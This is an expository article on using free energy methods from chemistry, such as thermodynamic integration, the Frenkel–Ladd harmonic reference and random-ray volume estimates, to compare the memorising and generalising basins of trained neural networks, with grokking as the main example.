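# Using free energy methods from molecular simulation to compare the basins of trained neural networks

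## Free energy, basins, and memorising and generalising solutions

Free energy methods are computer techniques from chemistry and physics for comparing the states of a system with many moving parts. Chemists use them to estimate how often a molecule takes each of its possible shapes, and how hard it is to pass from one shape to another. A neural network also has many coordinates, which are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training can produce quite different solutions. Two networks with the same architecture and the same score on the training examples may perform very differently on new ones, because one has in effect memorised the examples and the other has learned the rule behind them. Several groups have tried to compare such solutions using free energy methods. Interpreting their results requires a few ideas that are easiest to see in a molecule.

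### Two shapes of one molecule

Alanine dipeptide, a small molecule built like a short piece of protein, is a common test case for simulation methods. Its 22 atoms have 66 coordinates, but researchers usually describe its shape with two backbone angles, φ and ψ, as *Reactive Flux Matching* (2026) explains. In a vacuum, the molecule has two long-lived shapes, called C7eq and C7ax. A molecule in C7eq takes about 3.5 microseconds on average to reach C7ax, according to *Short-Time Infrequent Metadynamics for Improved Kinetics Inference* (2024). Simulations advance in steps of roughly a femtosecond, so simulating one crossing takes about 3.5 billion steps on average. C7ax is metastable, which means that it lasts long compared with the motion inside it, although another state, C7eq, is more stable.

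The relative stability of the two shapes is how much time the molecule spends in each over a very long period. The barrier is the region of low probability that the molecule must cross between them. *All Paths All at Once* (2026) puts the lowest pass between the two shapes about 33.5 kJ/mol above the lowest minimum of the starting state. Thermal energy at 300 K is about 2.5 kJ/mol, so a configuration at the pass is roughly 670,000 times less probable than one at the minimum. Raising the pass by 10 kJ/mol would make crossings about 55 times rarer but barely change the share of time the molecule spends in each shape over the long run.

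Many simulation methods exploit this independence by distorting the motion so that the molecule crosses more often, then correcting the statistics. Hénin, Lelièvre and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations*, point out that many such methods recover the odds but not the crossing rates.

Comparing the two shapes requires a boundary between them. Vandenhaute, Braeckevelt and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Event Sampling using Smooth Basin Classification*, run an energy minimisation from each configuration and label the configuration by the minimum it reaches. Their basins may contain several minima. For example, *The seeds of the future are in the present* (2025) describes the more stable state of alanine dipeptide as two minima, C5 and C7eq, separated by a barrier so low that the molecule crosses it freely at room temperature. The exact boundary between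 basins matters little for this molecule, since almost all the probability lies well inside them. Vandenhaute and colleagues computed the free energy difference with two different sets of coordinates, and the results agreed to within 1 kJ/mol.

### From atoms to parameters

Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, describe neural networks in the terms used for molecules. The loss, the error measure that training reduces, takes the place of energy, and the parameters take the place of atomic positions. A basin of attraction is the set of parameter settings from which steepest descent leads to a particular minimum of the loss. The passes between basins are saddle points, as in a molecule.

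They tried this on a network with one hidden layer that predicted which of four shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into. With three hidden nodes, they found 162 minima. With six hidden nodes (52 parameters), they found 19,045 minima and 34,052 saddle points. Listing minima one by one is clearly not feasible for a network of any useful size, which is a good reason to compare whole regions.

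The translation also needs a limit on the available space. Some changes to the parameters leave a network's outputs untouched. In many networks one can double the weights of one layer, halve those of the next and get the same function. Low loss can therefore stretch out to infinity, and the volume of a low-loss region may be infinite too. Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, gives the formal condition: the total weight over all parameters must be finite. Researchers ensure this with a bounded box, or with a prior, a probability density φ(w) over parameters w that typically favours small values. (This φ has nothing to do with the backbone angle.)

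Now take any region U of parameter space, n training examples and a mean training loss L(w). The partition function of U is its total statistical weight:

Z(U) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβL(w)) dw, with the integral running over U.

The constant β sets the temperature, discussed below. The free energy of the region is

F(U) = −ln Z(U).

The probability that a randomly drawn set of parameters lies in U is Z(U) divided by the partition function of the whole space. When one compares two regions A and B, this divisor cancels:

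F(A) − F(B) = ln [P(B) / P(A)].

A free energy difference is thus the natural logarithm of a probability ratio, measured in nats. A region whose free energy is 1 nat lower is about 2.7 times as probable, and one 10 nats lower is about 22,000 times as probable. For a molecule at 300 K, 1 nat corresponds to 2.5 kJ/mol.

The definition works for any region, such as a basin of attraction, a ball around one trained network, or all parameter settings with test accuracy above 99%. These regions have different free energies, so a free energy value means little unless the region's boundary is stated.

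If the loss is nearly constant across U and the prior is uniform over a box of volume V, the formula becomes F(U) ≈ nβL − ln(volume of U / V). Low loss and large volume both reduce the free energy. The logarithm of the volume is the entropy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a general version for β = 1 and the whole parameter space, in which the free energy is the average of nL plus the divergence between the sampled distribution and the prior. The divergence measures how far the data have narrowed the choice of parameters.

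When two states have equal energy, the one with more volume is more probable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable free energy surface*, consider a toy molecule of two particles whose energy is equally low at distances of 2.5 and 4.5. The longer distance is more probable because the second particle can be anywhere on a sphere around the first, and the larger sphere has 3.24 times the area, an entropy difference of 1.2 nats.

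### Temperature, Langevin dynamics and collective variables

Temperature, 1/β, sets how much low loss matters relative to large volume. Lowering it shifts probability from the largest region to the one with the lowest loss. A network has no physical temperature, so the researcher has to choose one. With β = 1 and the usual logarithmic loss, the formula gives the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters that follows from the prior and the data. Because n multiplies the loss, adding examples has the same effect on the loss term as lowering the temperature. Kozyrev, Lopatin and Pechen (2026), in *Generalization in Learning*, apply β to the mean loss, so their β corresponds to nβ here.

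Langevin dynamics is a standard way to draw parameters with these probabilities. Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill and adds Gaussian noise:

new w = w − α∇H(w) + √(2α) ξ, where H(w) = nβL(w) − ln φ(w).

Here α is a small step size and ξ is a fresh random vector. If run for long enough, the procedure visits each region in proportion to its partition function. This can take a long time, because barriers between regions hold up the sampler just as they hold up a molecule. Kozyrev and colleagues also use Langevin dynamics as a model of training itself. This is a looser use, because ordinary training gets its noise from picking small batches of examples. Kozyrev believes the same effects would appear there, but states this only as a belief.

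A collective variable summarises all the coordinates in a few numbers, often three or fewer (*A two-scale approach for sampling local free energy minimisers*, 2026). For alanine dipeptide, the angle φ is one such variable; for a network, candidates include test accuracy and the overall size of the parameters. Each value s of the variable corresponds to a slice of parameter space, and the free energy F(s) is minus the logarithm of that slice's weight. Plotting F(s) reduces a landscape with thousands of dimensions to a curve, where dips are candidate states and humps are candidate barriers. A poor variable can hide a barrier by lumping unlike configurations together. Hénin and colleagues describe the ideal variable for a transition as the committor, which is the probability that a system starting from a given configuration reaches one state before the other. Researchers rarely know the committor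 and mostly choose variables by chemical intuition.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has a memorising basin and a generalising basin, and there are 1,000 training examples. The mean training loss is lower by 0.001 in the memorising basin, but that basin has e²⁵ times less volume, a factor of about 72 billion. With β = 1 and a uniform prior,

F(generalising) − F(memorising) = 1,000 × 0.001 − 25 = −24 nats.

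The generalising basin's 25-nat advantage in volume outweighs the memorising basin's 1-nat advantage in loss. The net difference is 24 nats, which gives odds of about 26 billion to one in favour of the generalising basin.

In a network with 200,000 parameters, a basin needs to be only 0.0125% narrower than another in every direction to have e²⁵ times less volume. Width measurements must therefore be precise, because an error of 0.001% along every direction shifts the free energy estimate by 2 nats.

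If the training set grows to n examples while both volumes stay fixed, the difference becomes 0.001n − 25, which reaches zero at n = 25,000. Above that number the memorising basin is more probable, and at 50,000 examples it is more probable by 25 nats. With the original 1,000 examples, the memorising basin also becomes more probable if the temperature falls below 0.04.

The example is unrealistic in keeping the volumes fixed, because a memorising network has to accommodate every new example, while a network that applies the rule already gets it right. Kozyrev and colleagues assume that each added example removes about the same fraction of the zero-loss region. If each one shrank the memorising basin by slightly more than 0.1% and left the generalising basin unchanged, the shrinkage would outweigh the 0.001 nats gained from the lower loss, and the reversal would never happen.

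The 24 nats also do not affect how long a network stays in the memorising basin. That depends on the barrier, which may be a region of high loss, a passage with very little volume, or both.

### Grokking

The best-studied case of a network moving from a memorising solution to a generalising one is grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using small networks trained on tables of arithmetic. A typical task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 possible pairs. According to Kozyrev and colleagues, the network in the original experiments fitted its training pairs after about a thousand steps but took about a million to answer unseen pairs correctly.

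Whether generalisation is delayed depends on the amount of training data and on the task. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs, because with larger fractions the networks generalise without the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 15 runs on a different problem, sparse parity, in which test accuracy never lagged behind training accuracy.

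In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after it groks. They trained a small one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by combining rotations. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) at five values of k and adds them up. The five cosines peak together only at the correct answer. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

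Because they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could follow the mechanism during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set). The rotation mechanism then grew steadily until epoch 9,400, while training and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. This is a problem for using test performance as a collective variable, because it barely changes during the 8,000 epochs in which the network builds the general solution.

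### The circuit-efficiency account

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between two circuits. A circuit is a part of a network's computation that carries out one identifiable procedure, here either looking up memorised answers or applying the rule. Training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which favours circuits that produce large output scores from small parameters. The paper calls such circuits efficient. It proposes that the memorising circuit forms quickly, the generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, and training then shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. A minimal simulation with these three features grokked. Test loss never fell when the generalising circuit was made less efficient, and there was no delay when both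 circuits formed at the same speed.

On this account, a memorising circuit needs larger parameters for each additional example it stores, whereas a generalising circuit does not, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues measured both kinds of circuit, using random labels to obtain networks that could only memorise, and found the expected pattern. They also took networks that had already generalised and trained them further on a small subset of the data. Below a threshold subset size, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they named ungrokking. The threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. More examples therefore favour the generalising solution, which is the opposite of their effect in the worked example, where the volumes were fixed.

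In free energy terms, weight decay acts roughly like a Gaussian prior, and a solution with larger parameters has a lower prior density. Comparing efficiency then means comparing the lowest value of H in each solution, without regard to volume. Kozyrev attributes the whole advantage of the rule to volume. On his account, the memorised solution and the rule both lie in one connected region of zero loss, and the network drifts at random towards the part with the highest entropy, where he expects the rule to be. He does not report measuring either volume. The experiments of Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues also fit his account poorly, since both groups used the full training set at every step and so had no batch noise to drive a random drift. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their own account does not explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that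 gradient descent has some other built-in preference that works in the same direction as weight decay.

Varma and colleagues found that networks trained from random parameters reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started from a fully general solution reached it with only 800 to 1,000. The networks that started from the general solution also ended at lower training loss. The outcome therefore depended on the starting point, as would be expected if training were metastable, with networks getting stuck in a state that is not the best available. Very slow training with no barrier could produce the same result.

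### Two circuits are not two basins

A basin is a region of parameter space, and a single point in that space can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, so the two circuits need not correspond to different basins. Nanda and colleagues observed this in a network whose rotation mechanism grew for thousands of epochs while the network still held its memorised answers.

The model of Varma and colleagues shows when two circuits amount to two basins. It treats the network as a sum of two circuits with adjustable strengths. Both give the same answers on the training data, so the training loss depends only on their total strength, and weight decay determines how that total is divided. The penalty on a circuit of strength s is proportional to s^(2/κ), where κ describes how fast the output grows as the parameters grow. If κ is below 2, the penalty rises more and more steeply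 with s, so the total penalty is lowest when both circuits keep some strength. Their simulation used κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit with twice the parameter size of the generalising one. For these values, their theorem gives an optimum at which the generalising circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one. This is a single minimum, so both circuits are in the same basin.

If κ is above 2, the first bit of strength given to a second circuit carries the largest penalty, so each circuit on its own is a local minimum, with a barrier between them. The theory does not determine which case applies to a real network. On balance, the experiments suggest mixtures. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical dataset size ended with a clearly intermediate test accuracy, and in the ungrokking runs the balance between the circuits shifted smoothly with the amount of data. In larger networks, it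 is doubtful that circuits can be treated as separate, since they share weights. Dmitry, on the forum LessWrong, remarks that circuits do not separate neatly even in very simple cases.

Generalising solutions also occupy more than one region of parameter space. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the same periodic computation for modular addition can occupy a small part of a network or nearly all of it, depending on the learning rule. The partition functions of separate regions add, so a thousand equally weighted variants together have a free energy 6.9 nats lower than any one of them. A measurement over all parameters with high test accuracy includes this reduction, which a measurement around one trained network misses.

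## Thermodynamic integration around a single trained network

Comparing a memorising basin with a generalising one requires the partition function of each, which is the basin's total weight. Langevin dynamics samples typical parameters from a basin but does not directly give this weight. Chemists solve the same problem for molecules by starting from a simple system whose free energy they know, gradually changing it into the system of interest, and adding up the changes in free energy along the way.

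### Free energy perturbation

Take two distributions over the same parameters, A and B, with weights exp(−H_A) and exp(−H_B). An average over samples from A alone gives the free energy difference:

F_B − F_A = −ln ⟨exp(−(H_B − H_A))⟩_A,

where the angle brackets denote the average. This identity, which Robert Zwanzig published in 1954, is the basis of free energy perturbation. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) describes it as importance sampling: each sample from A counts in proportion to how much more weight it has under B.

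The identity is exact but useless in practice when samples from A almost never fall where B has most of its probability. Suppose A is a harmonic well in 1,000 independent directions, with H_A = kr²/2, where r is the distance from the centre and k is the spring constant, and B is the same well with k four times as large. A well in d directions has the partition function (2π/k)^(d/2), so the exact difference is 500 ln 4 = 693 nats. An error of 1% would be 7 nats, a factor of about 1,000 in probability.

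A typical sample from A has kr² close to 1,000, so H_B − H_A is about 1,500. The samples that dominate the average are much nearer the centre, with kr² of about 250, and A produces one less than once in 10¹³⁸ draws. With a million samples, the formula gives about 1,200 nats instead of 693. Sampling from the narrow well and working backwards gives about 450. Repeating either calculation would give much the same wrong answer, so only comparing the two directions reveals the error.

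Bayesian statistics has the same problem. In *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration*, Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier (2018) note that the negative log-likelihood of a non-trivial model is typically a two- or three-digit number. Its exponential is extremely large, and an average of such numbers varies greatly from one sample to the next.

The usual remedy is to take small steps. In the example, twenty stages that each raise k by about 7% would be enough. Typical values of r² would then differ by about 7% between neighbouring stages and vary by about 4.5% within each stage, so neighbouring stages would overlap well. *Rapid Neural Network Prediction of Linear Block Copolymer Free Energies* (2026) raises the repulsion between the two blocks of a chain molecule in small steps and sums the free energy differences, which is much more stable numerically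 than a single jump between the end states.

### Thermodynamic integration

With infinitely small steps, the sum becomes an integral. Define a family of distributions that turns A into B as λ goes from 0 to 1:

H_λ = (1 − λ)H_A + λH_B.

Let Z(λ) be the partition function and F(λ) = −ln Z(λ). Differentiating Z brings down a factor of −(H_B − H_A) inside the integral, and dividing by Z turns the result into an average:

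dF/dλ = ⟨H_B − H_A⟩_λ.

Integrating both sides gives

F_B − F_A = ∫ ⟨H_B − H_A⟩_λ dλ, from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

Each λ now requires only the average of H_B − H_A, not of an exponential, and a modest number of samples can estimate it well. In the example of the two wells, this average falls smoothly from 1,500 at λ = 0 to 375 at λ = 1. Simpson's rule with five evenly spaced values of λ gives 696 nats, while the exact value is 693. The error of about 3 nats comes entirely from the coarse spacing and corresponds to a factor of about 14 in probability.

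Statisticians usually let A be the prior and B the posterior, so that increasing λ gives the data more weight. Grzegorczyk and colleagues report that most of the variability then comes from the end near the prior, where the parameters are almost random and the likelihood fluctuates greatly. A common remedy is to set the values of λ to the fifth powers of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, which makes the first step away from the prior only 0.00001 when there are eleven stages.

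### Starting from a harmonic well

In 1984, Daan Frenkel and Anthony Ladd introduced a different reference system for crystals, the Einstein crystal, in which a spring ties each atom to its lattice position and the atoms do not interact. Its free energy follows from the formula for a harmonic well. *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the free energy difference between this reference and any other system gives that system's absolute free energy, which allows crystal phases to be ranked by stability.

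The method suits a single basin because the reference can lie entirely inside it. *Systematic and accurate anharmonic formation free energies of metastable defects* (2026) uses it this way for defects in crystals. It defines the basin by steepest descent and places the Einstein crystal far enough inside that the boundary does not affect the reference's free energy.

For a neural network, one would centre the well on a trained set of parameters w₀. Using the well alone, without the integration, takes less computation. Ballard and colleagues did this for their small networks, approximating the partition function of each minimum from the curvature of the loss there. The approximation is good if the loss is quadratic over the region that contributes most to the partition function. In a network, many directions are almost flat at the minimum, and the curvature at one point gives little information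 about how far the low-loss region extends along them. Thermodynamic integration corrects the harmonic estimate for the region's true shape, provided that the sampler explores it.

### The Bennett acceptance ratio

Free energy perturbation uses samples from one distribution only. Charles Bennett's acceptance ratio, from 1976, uses samples from both. Suppose that someone mixes equal numbers of samples from A and B. The probability that a given sample came from B is

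p(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(H_B − H_A − ΔF)),

where ΔF = F_B − F_A is unknown. Bennett's estimate is the value of ΔF at which the sum of p(B) over the samples from A equals the sum of p(A) over the samples from B. Samples from the region of overlap contribute most, and the extreme exponentials of the one-sided formula have little influence.

The multistate version, which Michael Shirts and John Chodera published in 2008, pools the samples from a ladder of distributions and solves for all the free energies at once. In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016), Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues prefer it to thermodynamic integration because it has the lowest known variance among estimators that reweight samples, needs no numerical integration, and gives an error estimate that responds to poor overlap. The two methods agreed closely on the volumes they measured. The multistate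 version still needs a ladder, because neighbouring distributions must overlap. *Assessing generative modeling approaches for free energy estimates in condensed matter* (2025) used 100 stages and up to 100 million energy evaluations for crystals of about 200 particles.

### Volumes of basins in sphere packings

The closest physical precedent for measuring a network's basins comes from packings of soft spheres. Spheres packed tightly in a box jam in one of a huge number of disordered arrangements, each a minimum of the energy. Physicists wanted to count these minima, and their number equals the total volume of configuration space divided by the mean basin volume.

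Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, treated the volume of a basin as a partition function. In their calculation the energy is zero everywhere inside the basin and infinite outside, so that only volume counts. They then added a spring that pulls the configuration towards the minimum, and sampled at a range of spring constants k. The volume v follows from

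−ln v = F(k_max) − ½ ∫ ⟨r²⟩_k dk, from k = 0 to k_max.

At k_max the spring holds more than 90% of the harmonic distribution inside the basin, so F(k_max) is the known harmonic value with a small correction for the part outside. As k falls to zero, the configuration spreads into the rest of the basin. The program checks whether each proposed move stays inside by running a full energy minimisation from the new position, and rejects the move if the minimisation ends at a different minimum.

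They tested the method on packings of 8 to 16 disks, which are small enough for a direct count. They drew up to 100 million random configurations, minimised the energy from each, and recorded how often each minimum came up. These frequencies matched the basin volumes from the free energy method.

Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues extended the measurements to packings of 24 to 128 spheres in three dimensions in *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (2015). They measured about 1,000 basins for each size, and each basin took 10 to 300 hours. They ran copies of the system with different spring constants in parallel and let copies with neighbouring spring constants swap configurations. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) explains that such swaps help because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies far out in its corners,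 and a single random walk can spend a very long time in one corner.

The same geometry rules out estimating the basin's volume by scattering random points around the minimum and counting how many fall inside. For disordered packings of 32 spheres, the 2016 paper found that only about one point in 10³⁰ is in the basin at the distances where most of its volume lies. Measuring the basin's extent along random straight lines can also reach those distances, but it relies on its own assumptions about the basin's shape.

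Later work has cast doubt on part of these results. *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* (Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani, 2024) compared popular minimisation routines with a precise solver of the steepest-descent equation. The popular routines are much faster, but they can carry a configuration over a ridge into a neighbouring basin. For packings of more than about 64 disks, two widely used routines almost never reached the correct minimum from a random starting point. These routines made the measured basins appear too large, and the error grew with system size. Since all the basins together must fill the same space, other basins must come out too small. The earlier study of 128 spheres used a different fast routine, and its larger volumes may have a similar bias.

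A basin of attraction in a neural network would have the same problem. Practical training algorithms use momentum, large steps and random batches of examples, so the parameters from which they reach a solution differ from its steepest-descent basin. One alternative is to define the boundary by the loss, or by training and test accuracy, which a program can check without running a minimisation. Another is to weight each point by exp(−nβL), as in the definition of the partition function, so that high-loss regions contribute almost nothing.

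### The 2019 experiment on a neural network

In *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, Baldock and Marzari (2019) adapted the Frenkel–Ladd method to neural networks to determine whether three hidden layers or one gave the more probable model of the same data. They compared two architectures rather than two basins, but most of the steps would be the same for comparing basins.

The data were 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 50 of each digit, all shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Every hidden layer had 40 units. The prior was uniform over a box 50 times wider than the usual range of starting parameters. The box was this wide because trained parameters reached about 30 times the starting range, and a narrower box might have excluded good solutions.

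For each network, the calculation went as follows:

1. Train the network to a loss of essentially zero and call the resulting parameters w₀.
2. Sample parameters at β = 1, starting from w₀, and record the mean squared displacement of each parameter.
3. Build a harmonic well around w₀ in which each parameter has its own spring constant, equal to one over its mean squared displacement. The well is diagonal, meaning that it ignores correlations between parameters, because its partition function inside the box is then known exactly.
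4. Sample 100 intermediate distributions that blend the network's cost into the harmonic well, and integrate with Simpson's rule.

Baldock and Marzari sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the parameters a random momentum, follows their motion across the loss surface (here for 100 steps), and accepts or rejects the end point. They ran 28 independent calculations for each network. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes, and the ranges are standard deviations between runs.

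| | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10,690 | 13,970 |
| Log of the likelihood integrated over the box | 19,793 ± 13 | 26,475 ± 173 |
| Log of the volume of the box | 19,946 | 28,960 |
| Free energy (nats) | 153 | 2,485 |

The free energy is the third row minus the second, and it is 2,332 nats lower for the shallow network. The deep network's two extra layers add 6,682 to the log of the integral but 9,014 to the log of the box volume. Baldock and Marzari caution that more data or a different prior could favor the deep network instead.

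There are reasons to doubt the free energy estimates. The method assumes that the sampled distribution is concentrated around w₀, but only the box keeps the sampler there. A free energy of 153 nats over 10,690 parameters implies that the distribution is about as spread out as a box with sides only 1.4% shorter than the prior's. For the deep network, the sides would be 16% shorter. If the estimates are right, the parameters range over most of the box rather than staying in a well around one minimum.

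The deep network's result is also strangely poor. A model with no parameters that assigns probability 0.1 to every digit has a free energy of 500 ln 10 = 1,151 nats, which is 1,334 nats better than the deep network. The very wide prior may penalise the deep network that heavily, or the sampler may have missed much of the network's posterior mass. Reordering the 40 units of a hidden layer gives an equivalent solution elsewhere in parameter space, and a sampler that stays near w₀ misses these copies. Each layer has 40! orderings, which contribute ln 40! ≈ 110 nats, so counting them all would narrow the gap between the two networks by 221 nats, not enough to change which network has the lower free energy.

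In the same paper, Baldock and Marzari studied the effect of temperature on the three-layer network. The test loss was lowest near β = 1 for training sets of 50 and 500 images, and at a higher temperature for 5,000. Sampling at β = 1 gave a lower test loss than ordinary training. As the temperature rose, the network gradually stopped fitting the training data. Baldock and Marzari welcomed this because a sudden jump would have made sampling much harder. Grokking looks more like the difficult case, since a sampler that starts in a memorising solution may take a very long time to leave it.

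### From two architectures to two basins

Adapting the experiment to compare a memorising and a generalising solution would remove some of these difficulties. Both solutions belong to the same network, so the box is the same and its volume cancels. The reordered copies cancel too, unless one solution has interchangeable or inactive units. But each basin would need an explicit boundary, because a run that started from the memorising solution could otherwise drift into the generalising one and measure a mixture of the two.

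Precision would be the main obstacle. The deep network's results had a standard deviation of 173 nats across runs, so the mean of 28 runs has a standard error of about 33 nats. The difference between two such means would be uncertain by about 46 nats, almost twice the 24-nat gap in the earlier worked example. The shallow network's standard error was only 2.5 nats. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that numerical error doesn't matter when the volumes differ by more than the error. A gap of thousands of nats would be easy to detect in either network.

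Later applications of thermodynamic integration to network weights appear to be few. Baldock and Marzari were encouraged by a related method, annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal published in 2001. Each run starts from an easy distribution, such as the prior, and moves towards the target through many small changes, multiplying together the ratios of unnormalized probabilities between successive distributions. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the ratio of partition functions, even if the sampler lags behind the changing distribution. The successes they cite are on Boltzmann machines, deep belief networks and deep generative models. In those studies the network's weights stay fixed and the sampler moves through the states of its units or hidden variables, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would work on the weights.

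### Integrating directly from one state to the other

Two separate calculations each produce a large number, and the difference between the numbers may be small. Grzegorczyk and colleagues give an example with two models of diabetes risk, one of which includes age as an extra variable. Averaging each model's likelihood over its prior and then taking the logarithm gives −257.2 and −259.9. A 1% error in either value is about 2.6 nats, almost as large as the difference between them.

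They propose integrating directly from the posterior of one model to that of the other:

ln [p(data | model 2) / p(data | model 1)] = ∫ ⟨ln (likelihood under model 2 / likelihood under model 1)⟩_τ dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

The quantity averaged is a difference between two similar models, so most of its fluctuations cancel. The path also avoids the noisy region near the prior, which separate calculations for the two models would each pass through. Grzegorczyk and colleagues compare this to a paired test, which is more sensitive than an unpaired one. They report significantly lower variance than the best existing forms of thermodynamic integration on standard regression data and a model of gene regulation.

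Their path blends one likelihood into another, which does not help with two basins of the same network. Both basins have the same loss and the same prior, and differ only in where they lie. A direct path would have to carry the sampler from one place to the other. One way is to add a spring with a moving centre c(s), which starts at the memorising solution and ends at the generalising one:

H_s(w) = H(w) + (κ/2)|w − c(s)|².

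The derivative of the free energy is then κ⟨(c(s) − w) · c′(s)⟩, the average pull of the spring along the route. Two more integrations, one inside each basin, remove the spring's contribution.

The choice of route affects the difficulty of the calculation but not its result. Neighbouring stages must overlap, which limits how far the centre can move at a time. With κ = 100, the spring alone lets each parameter vary by about 0.1, so two solutions 50 units apart would need around 500 stages. A softer spring needs fewer stages, but it may let the sampler reach two separate low-loss regions halfway along and get stuck in either. Reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other would shorten the route. Running the path in both directions would provide a check, since the two results differ if the sampler lags behind the moving centre.

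The direct path saves effort only if the two solutions have a lot in common. If most directions are about equally wide in both basins, their contributions cancel and the integral measures only the differences. Errors build up when the path crosses a long stretch of parameter space outside both basins, and using a separate well for each solution may then be better.

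## Measuring the volume around a trained network along random directions

Thermodynamic integration needs long sampling runs at many intermediate stages. A much faster method is to move away from the trained parameters in random straight lines and measure how far you can go before the network performs noticeably worse. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare networks that generalise well with networks that do not. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) revised the method and explained why it tends to greatly underestimate the volume.

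### From radii to a volume

Start from the trained parameters w₀, called the anchor, and pick a random direction u of length 1. Move away from w₀ until some cost passes a cutoff, and call the distance r(u). Huang and colleagues used the training loss as the cost, a cutoff of 0.1 and 3,000 directions. For a network with d parameters, the volume is

V = ω_d ⟨r(u)^d⟩,

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and the angle brackets denote the average over all directions. When two networks have the same architecture, ω_d cancels, and only the two averages matter.

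The formula is exact for a star domain, a region that contains the line segment from the anchor to each of its points. The basin in this method is therefore all points reachable from w₀ in a straight line without the cost exceeding the cutoff.

Scherlis and Belrose replace the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities have moved from the anchor's. They average it over a set of inputs and use a cutoff of 0.01 nats. The divergence is zero at the anchor even if training stopped short of a minimum, and it requires no labels. Low divergence is also a much stricter condition than low loss, because two networks can both have a low loss and still behave differently. Scherlis and Belrose expect the resulting regions to be more compact and closer to star-shaped.

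The comparison between a memorising solution and a generalising one depends on the inputs used to measure the divergence. Both give nearly the same answers on the training examples, so the divergence there hardly separates them. On unseen inputs they disagree, so they fall in separate regions. But memorising networks also make different mistakes from one another on unseen inputs, so the region around one of them contains only a small part of all the memorising solutions.

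In a set of handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used, several pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value. To keep the volume finite, they use the Gaussian distribution from which training draws its starting parameters as a prior φ. Each ray then contributes the integral of φ(w₀ + su) s^(d−1) over distances s from 0 to r(u), instead of r(u)^d. The volume becomes the probability that parameters drawn from φ land in the region. The negative logarithm of this probability is a free energy of the same kind as in the work on sphere packings.

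### Rare long rays

The average of r^d depends on rays that a small sample almost never includes. Suppose that a network has 1,000 parameters and that ln r follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 1,000 ln r has a standard deviation σ of 100 nats, and the logarithm of the average of r^1000 exceeds the typical value of 1,000 ln r by σ²/2, or 5,000 nats. An average over 100 rays would typically recover about 250 of those 5,000 nats, and an average over a million rays about 470.

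The example is extreme, because the rays that supply the missing 5,000 nats would be about 22,000 times longer than a typical ray. A real region may have no such rays, but the problem also occurs in simple shapes. An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 along 500 axes and 10 along the other 500 has a log volume 500 ln 10 = 1,151 nats above that of a ball of radius 1. A random ray points partly along every axis, so the short axes typically limit its length to about 1.4. Averaging over 100 rays gives roughly 400 nats, which is about 750 too low. The estimates from individual rays differ by only about 22 nats, so the error can't be detected from the sample.

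Scherlis and Belrose show that the estimate is almost always too low, so it is in effect a lower bound on the volume. Because the estimate is correct on average and can't be negative, the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 1 in 10^m.

However, comparing two lower bounds does not reliably show which region is larger. A ball of radius 2 in 1,000 dimensions has a log volume of 693 nats on the same scale, and rays measure it exactly. Rays would therefore rank the ball about 300 nats above the ellipsoid, although the ellipsoid is 458 nats larger. If memorising and generalising solutions differ in how unequal their widths are, rays could rank them wrongly too.

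### Sampling the flat directions more often

Importance sampling reduces the error by sending more rays in directions where the region is likely to extend far, and giving each of those rays less weight. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction u by a preconditioner, a matrix P with determinant 1, and measure the radius r along v = Pu. Each ray then contributes (r/|v|)^d. This is equivalent to stretching the coordinates to make the region rounder. If the region is an ellipsoid and P matches its axes exactly, every ray gives the right volume.

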